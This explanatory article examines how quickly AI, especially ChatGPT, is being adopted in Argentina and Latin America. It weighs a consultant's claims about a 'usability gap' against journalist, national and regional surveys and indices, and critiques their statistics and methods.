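Argentine journalists use ChatGPT for both kinds of task. *Usos del ChatGPT en la prensa escrita de Argentina*, by Ibarreche, De Toma and colleagues at the University of Buenos Aires, reports a survey of people who write for newspapers, magazines and news sites. The 30-question online survey ran from 25 September to 25 October 2024. Of the 107 respondents, 88 (82.2%) had used ChatGPT in their work. Two-thirds of those users turned to it at least two days a week, and 95.5% found it useful. The most common uses included generating ideas, summarising reports, searching for information and writing articles.

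The 82.2% applies only to the journalists who replied, and the researchers do not present it as an estimate for the Argentine press. They distributed the questionnaire through their own networks, university accounts and two press unions, and 87.9% of the replies came from the city and province of Buenos Aires. Journalists interested in ChatGPT were probably more likely to respond. The survey does show that regular use was common among a varied group, with replies from Clarín, La Nación, Infobae and two large provincial papers, La Voz in Córdoba and El Litoral in Santa Fe.

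Errors come up less in the journalists' answers than one might expect. The warnings about hallucinations, algorithmic bias and the need for constant human supervision come from the researchers. When asked about the challenges ahead, the journalists they quote feared a loss of rigour, creativity, knowledge of the trade and jobs. "Loss of rigour" may include false facts, but it could equally mean lazy reporting. Only 18.7% of respondents thought the profession was in danger. The survey gives no count of how often ChatGPT had misled them, and the researchers planned to ask in later interviews how journalists judge the quality of what they make with it.

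Of the journalists, 77.5% said their outlet had no policy on ChatGPT, and only one reported that theirs had written a style manual. About 71% wanted media organisations to promote training. This gives some support to Vivas's 2023 call for training, in a voluntary form, but a newsroom also needs a rule about who checks what before publication.

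## How fast AI would spread in Latin America: the 2024 article and the 2026 remarks

Vivas gave his fullest account of how AI spreads in a four-page article in the OEI's *Iberoamérica 4.0*, a June 2024 issue of the magazine *Pódium*. The Organisation of Ibero-American States (OEI) is an intergovernmental body for education, science and culture. Vivas argued that people now take up new technology faster than ever, but that organisations have stalled on predictive AI, which he thinks could help them most.

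### Why ChatGPT spread faster than the telephone

Vivas wrote that smartphones did not exist thirty years ago and that 70% of Latin Americans now use them. Internet use grew from almost none among the public in the early 1990s to 76% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean, with rates of 88% in Argentina and 90% in Chile. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the telephone took about eight decades.

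Vivas took the smartphone figure from GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and the internet figures from the World Bank. He cited no source for the ChatGPT and telephone figures, but both have a basis. UBS analysts estimated from web traffic that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, its second full month. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users that November, so only the date of the milestone is an estimate. The world had about 100 million telephones in the mid-1950s, roughly eight decades after Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 patent. But families and offices shared telephones, so if three people used each one, the telephone had 100 million users by about 1930.

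The comparison also ignores population growth, since 100 million people were about 3.6% of humanity in 1955 and 1.3% in 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil more fairly measured how many years an invention took to reach a quarter of Americans. By his count, the telephone took about 35 years and the web took seven.

ChatGPT spread faster than the telephone mainly because it didn't need new wires. A telephone company had to run a line to each new subscriber's building and connect it to an exchange, and Argentine households could wait years for a line from the state company ENTel. Early subscribers also had few people to call. With n telephones there are n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so ten allow 45 and a thousand allow 499,500. ChatGPT was fully useful to its first user, and the hundred-millionth needed only an account and a device they already owned.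 OpenAI had to pay for more servers, but it didn't have to install anything in people's homes.

Vivas presented smartphones and the internet as earlier examples of fast adoption. They also allowed ChatGPT to spread so fast, because other companies had already spent decades connecting its users. The United Nations' economic commission for the region (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish) gives much the same explanation. Its *AI solutions use in Latin America and the Caribbean 2025* (2025) attributes the region's heavy use of AI websites to mobile internet (70% of the population in 2024), a young population, and tools that need neither training nor advanced hardware.

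Vivas's own explanation was Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology advances exponentially although people intuitively expect a straight line. He quoted Kurzweil's estimate that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at today's rate, under the heading "Ten thousand years in a hundred years". Both numbers can follow from the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives

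10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years,

while counting each at its starting rate gives 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) = 10,230. Nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress", so neither figure should be taken very seriously.

The law is also mainly about what technology can do, and Vivas was explaining how many people use it. Adoption cannot pass 100%. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, in which the share of users p grows at a rate of

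r · p · (1 − p),

where r is a constant. Growth looks exponential while p is small, is fastest when half the population has joined, and then slows. ChatGPT's first two months therefore do not show how far or how fast it would go afterwards. Vivas also cited Google searches about AI, which had a notable peak in July 2023, nearly a year before his article. People may simply have stopped searching for ChatGPT once they knew where to find it.

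Neither the 2024 article nor Vivas's surviving interviews contain a dated forecast for the region. The article describes growth up to 2024 and says that organisations have a long way to go, but it gives no target year or percentage. In 2023 Vivas guessed that ChatGPT would disappear into other products, but that guess was about the form it would take, not how fast it would spread. If that happens, adoption will be harder to count, because people whose email program drafts replies may not think of themselves as using AI.

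### The usability gap

Vivas observed that interest in generative AI was growing while adoption of predictive AI in business had stalled. He called this the *brecha de usabilidad*, or usability gap. He cited a RockingData survey in which 68% of respondents used generative AI in daily life but only 28% of business leaders said their organisations used predictive models.

The article doesn't give the number of respondents, their countries, the survey dates or how RockingData recruited them. With 100 business leaders, the 28% would have a margin of sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. With 25, the margin would be about eighteen. The error could be larger if RockingData mostly asked its clients and contacts. A single survey also can't show that adoption has stalled, because that takes measurements from at least two dates.

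There is a further problem in comparing the 68% with the 28%. They differ both in who uses the AI and in which kind of AI it is:

| | Generative AI | Predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 68% | not given |
| Organisations | not given | 28% |

Suppose that 65% of the organisations used generative AI. They would then be almost level with individuals, and the problem would lie with predictive AI in particular. If only 30% did, organisations would be slow with both kinds, and the problem would more likely lie in how they take up technology. Writing g for this missing percentage, the 40-point gap splits into

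68 − 28 = (68 − g) + (g − 28).

The first part is the difference between individuals and organisations, and the second is the difference between generative and predictive AI. But this measures the effect of the kind of AI only among organisations, and individuals could be quite different. Vivas said in 2023 that people use AI when Waze guides them home, and Waze works by predicting travel times. If 90% of individuals use predictive AI in this sense, it is more popular with them than generative AI. Properly separating the two differences therefore requires all four numbers, of which Vivas gave two.

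Vivas, whose company sells predictive AI, also wrote, without citing a source, that organisations using it report significant improvements in efficiency, innovation and competitiveness. Well-run firms with good data are more likely to adopt such models and would probably do well without them.

Still, his judgement deserves some weight, because a consultant who works inside companies sees why projects fail, and companies seldom publish their failures. His explanation of the gap is also plausible without the survey. Unlike ChatGPT, a predictive model needs a strategy, staff who can work with data, rules for managing that data, and legal and ethical review. Each organisation has to build these for itself. Vivas used "creators" of predictive technology to mean people who understand how AI could serve their organisation's goals, whether or not they write code.

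### How many Argentines use AI

*Encuesta Nacional sobre Adopción de IA en Argentina* (Avenburg, Bendersky and colleagues, 2025) was a larger and better-documented survey. It covered 1,589 adults from an online panel in August and September 2025, with quotas for gender, age, education, social class and region. Of these, 45.5% used generative AI for personal purposes, far below the 68% that RockingData had reported more than a year earlier. Only 28.5% of these users used it almost every day, or about 13% of all respondents. Because the panel was online, the share among all Argentine adults is probably lower.

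Use of generative AI varied more with age and income than with gender. The survey found that 63.9% of people born between 1997 and 2012 used it, compared with 29% of those born between 1946 and 1964. Among people with high incomes, 58.9% used it, compared with 29.7% of those with low incomes. Women used it slightly more than men.

Use was lower at work, where 27.5% of employed respondents used generative AI for their jobs or were exploring it. Most workplace users relied on free versions, and only 6.2% said their organisation paid. 16% reported that their organisation had an AI strategy, and 13.7% had received training at work. These figures support half of Vivas's usability gap, the claim that organisations trail individuals in adopting AI. The survey covers only generative AI, so a difference in the kind of AI cannot explain that lag. The survey also cannot show whether organisations are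 even slower with predictive AI.

The survey also shows that El Cronista was wrong to say that 71% of workplace users *only* looked for information, because respondents could choose several uses and the percentages add up to more than 200%. Searching was the most common use, but 27.5% of workplace users also summarised, translated or interpreted texts, and 26.2% analysed data and reports.

In the same El Cronista article, apparently from 2026, Vivas said that in all Argentine companies most people use AI, "whether they admit it or not". "All companies" is almost certainly too broad, though it is possible that half of employees overall now use AI. In the survey, even among registered employees, 31.2% said they used it. Some employees surely hide their use, and many non-users were considering starting. For the true figure to reach half, about 27% of those who said no would have to have been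 hiding their use or have started since.

Vivas may have been describing the companies he knows. A survey by Microsoft, which sells generative AI tools, found that 80% of Argentine workers in the knowledge economy already used them, according to another article in El Cronista. That figure and the 27.5% could both be roughly right, since Microsoft's covers software firms and similar businesses, while the 27.5% includes shops, building sites and farms.

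### Counting companies

Google executive Adriana Noreña gave figures that seem to contradict the usability gap, since they show AI use to be more common among companies than among people. In an interview with the news agency AFP that Jalisco TV republished, she said that 48% of people and 56% of companies in Latin America were using AI, citing unnamed studies.

It matters a great deal what makes a company a user. If one employee with a chatbot is enough, companies will nearly always come out ahead of people. Suppose each employee uses AI with a probability of 27.5%, independently of the others. The chance that a company of ten has at least one user is

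1 − 0.725¹⁰ ≈ 0.96,

so 96% of such companies would count as users even if no manager had ever made a decision about AI. Vivas rejected this way of counting in 2024, when he wrote that individual use by employees does not mean that the organisation is using AI to reach its goals. He was right about that.

Counting results instead of users has other problems. *IA en el mundo corporativo* (2025), by the German business-software company SAP, found that 43% of companies in the region were already getting tangible results from AI. Companies were asked when their AI efforts would affect the business, and could answer "already", "within a year" or "in two to four years". In Colombia, the shares for these answers add up to 100%, so companies with no AI efforts do not appear in the results.

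*fAIr Tech Radar* (Cruz, Mora and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm, IDB Lab, surveyed 75 companies in nine countries and scored the maturity of their AI use, including its governance, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.9. Large companies scored 3.3 and micro and small ones 2.5, but corporations, the biggest category, scored only 2.6. The study attributes this to internal bureaucracy, which limits how well they apply global policies locally. That fits Vivas's complaint in El Cronista that strategy often stays in a PowerPoint while marketing, sales and operations each take their own approach. The survey covered only about eight companies per country, so the differences between sizes may reflect a few unusual firms, and it cannot show what share of the region's companies use AI. For small and medium-sized firms, the study cites a Microsoft figure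 that 31% had invested in AI by 2024.

### Differences between countries

ECLAC measured adoption by counting visits to about 260 AI websites. In April 2025, Latin America and the Caribbean accounted for 14% of these visits worldwide, though the region had only 11% of the world's internet users. Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Peru, Argentina and Chile made 86% of the region's visits, largely because they have big digital markets. Generative AI received 78% of the region's visits, compared with 74% worldwide, while more advanced tools, such as development platforms, received a smaller share than they did worldwide.

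This looks like Vivas's usability gap on a regional scale, with many people using ready-made tools and few building on them. But ECLAC's method relies on visits to AI websites, so it cannot detect most of the predictive AI that Vivas was writing about, such as a bank's fraud model or a clinic's patient forecast, which companies run on their own networks.

Argentina ranks in the middle on a broader measure. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, a joint project of ECLAC and Chile's national AI centre, scored adoption in 19 countries on a scale of 0 to 100. Argentina came tenth with 49.57, just under the average of 50.29. Brazil led with 71.15, followed by Peru and Colombia. Argentina did better in innovation and development, where it came third with 47.11, against an average of 31.13. So the country seems better at developing AI than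 at getting it into general use.

These are index points, not percentages of people or companies. The adoption score combines generative AI use and web traffic with digital government and the size of high- and medium-technology industry. Advanced factories may use little AI, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a country's companies have adopted it. None of these regional sources gives the share of organisations that use predictive models, which is the number most needed to test Vivas's claim.

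Soto and colleagues also make a more dramatic claim about speed than he does, writing that the internet took over two decades to reach 90% of its potential users and AI only three years. This is hard to reconcile with the 45.5% of connected Argentine adults who used generative AI in 2025. The numbers closely resemble those in a chart that the American investor Mary Meeker published in May 2025, where 90% was the share of users *outside North America*. If that chart is the source, the comparison shows how quickly ChatGPT became international but does not measure how many potential users it had reached.

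### Talent, old systems and competitive advantage

By 2026 Vivas was separating individual from organisational adoption more clearly than in his 2024 article. In the short El Cronista piece in which he named trust as an obstacle for organisations, he put two others first. He said they lacked people with the technical knowledge to carry out projects, and that integrating with older software was very hard.

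A hypothetical insurer illustrates why integration is difficult. It keeps policies in a system from the 1990s, claims in a newer one and payments in a third. One system identifies customers by national identity number, another by policy number, and the third by names that clerks have spelled in several ways. A fraud-detection model needs each customer's records from all three. If the insurer matches them incorrectly, a stranger's suspicious claims can end up on an honest customer's record, and a more advanced algorithm will not fix that.

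Some Argentine companies have managed it. El Cronista reports that Life Seguros, a large life insurer, uses software to read claim documents and a predictive model to estimate fraud risk. The system then follows a set of rules to pay simple claims automatically and send complicated ones to an analyst. The company expected to settle 15% of cases automatically and reached 30%. Its parent, Grupo ST, has partnered with RockingData to speed up its data strategy, although the article does not say that RockingData built this system.

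The talent obstacle is well supported. Soto and colleagues scored the region's basic AI literacy nearly twice as high as its professional training and four times as high as its advanced specialist talent. ECLAC lists a shortage of specialists among the likely reasons the region consumes more AI than it builds.

Vivas also blamed managers who see AI as magic. Soto and colleagues describe an experiment in Chile that taught executives about AI. The organisers picked 90 companies and randomly assigned their executives to either a specialised course on AI in business or an introductory one. After the specialised course, executives rated their own understanding at 7.0 out of 10, up from 5.57, and their comfort with AI-based decisions at 8.14, up from 6.21. About a year later, half of their companies had a person or department responsible for AI, against 37.5% in the other group. They also reported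 using more AI tools.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary survey, because the two groups should have been similar at the start. But the results are preliminary, and the executives rated themselves. The 37.5% figure is exactly three-eighths, which is impossible for a group of 45, so some companies had dropped out unless the groups were unequal from the beginning. If only eight or sixteen were left, one or two companies could account for the whole difference. The experiment gives some support to Vivas's view that managers need training, but it doesn't show how much training achieves.

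Before the June 2026 business event in Mendoza, Los Andes headlines quoted Vivas as saying that AI was no longer the future and had become "a business decision" (Laciar, in *La inteligencia artificial dejó de ser futuro*). Another Los Andes headline quoted him calling Mendoza the kind of place where AI has "real and measurable impact", but it included no measurement. After the event, Chiani reported Vivas's warning that AI is "a tool, but not a differentiator".

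This last remark seems to conflict with the 2024 article, which says predictive models give companies a crucial strategic advantage. Vivas may have meant only ready-made tools such as chatbots. If two Mendoza wineries pay for the same chatbot, neither gains an advantage over the other from having it. If one of them also has twenty years of well-kept harvest records, it can train a forecasting model that its rival cannot buy. In that case Vivas was still arguing, as in 2024, that companies should look beyond ready-made tools to their own data. But he may have become more sceptical of predictive AI as well, since any advantage from it shrinks as competitors build similar models, and the quoted words fit either view.
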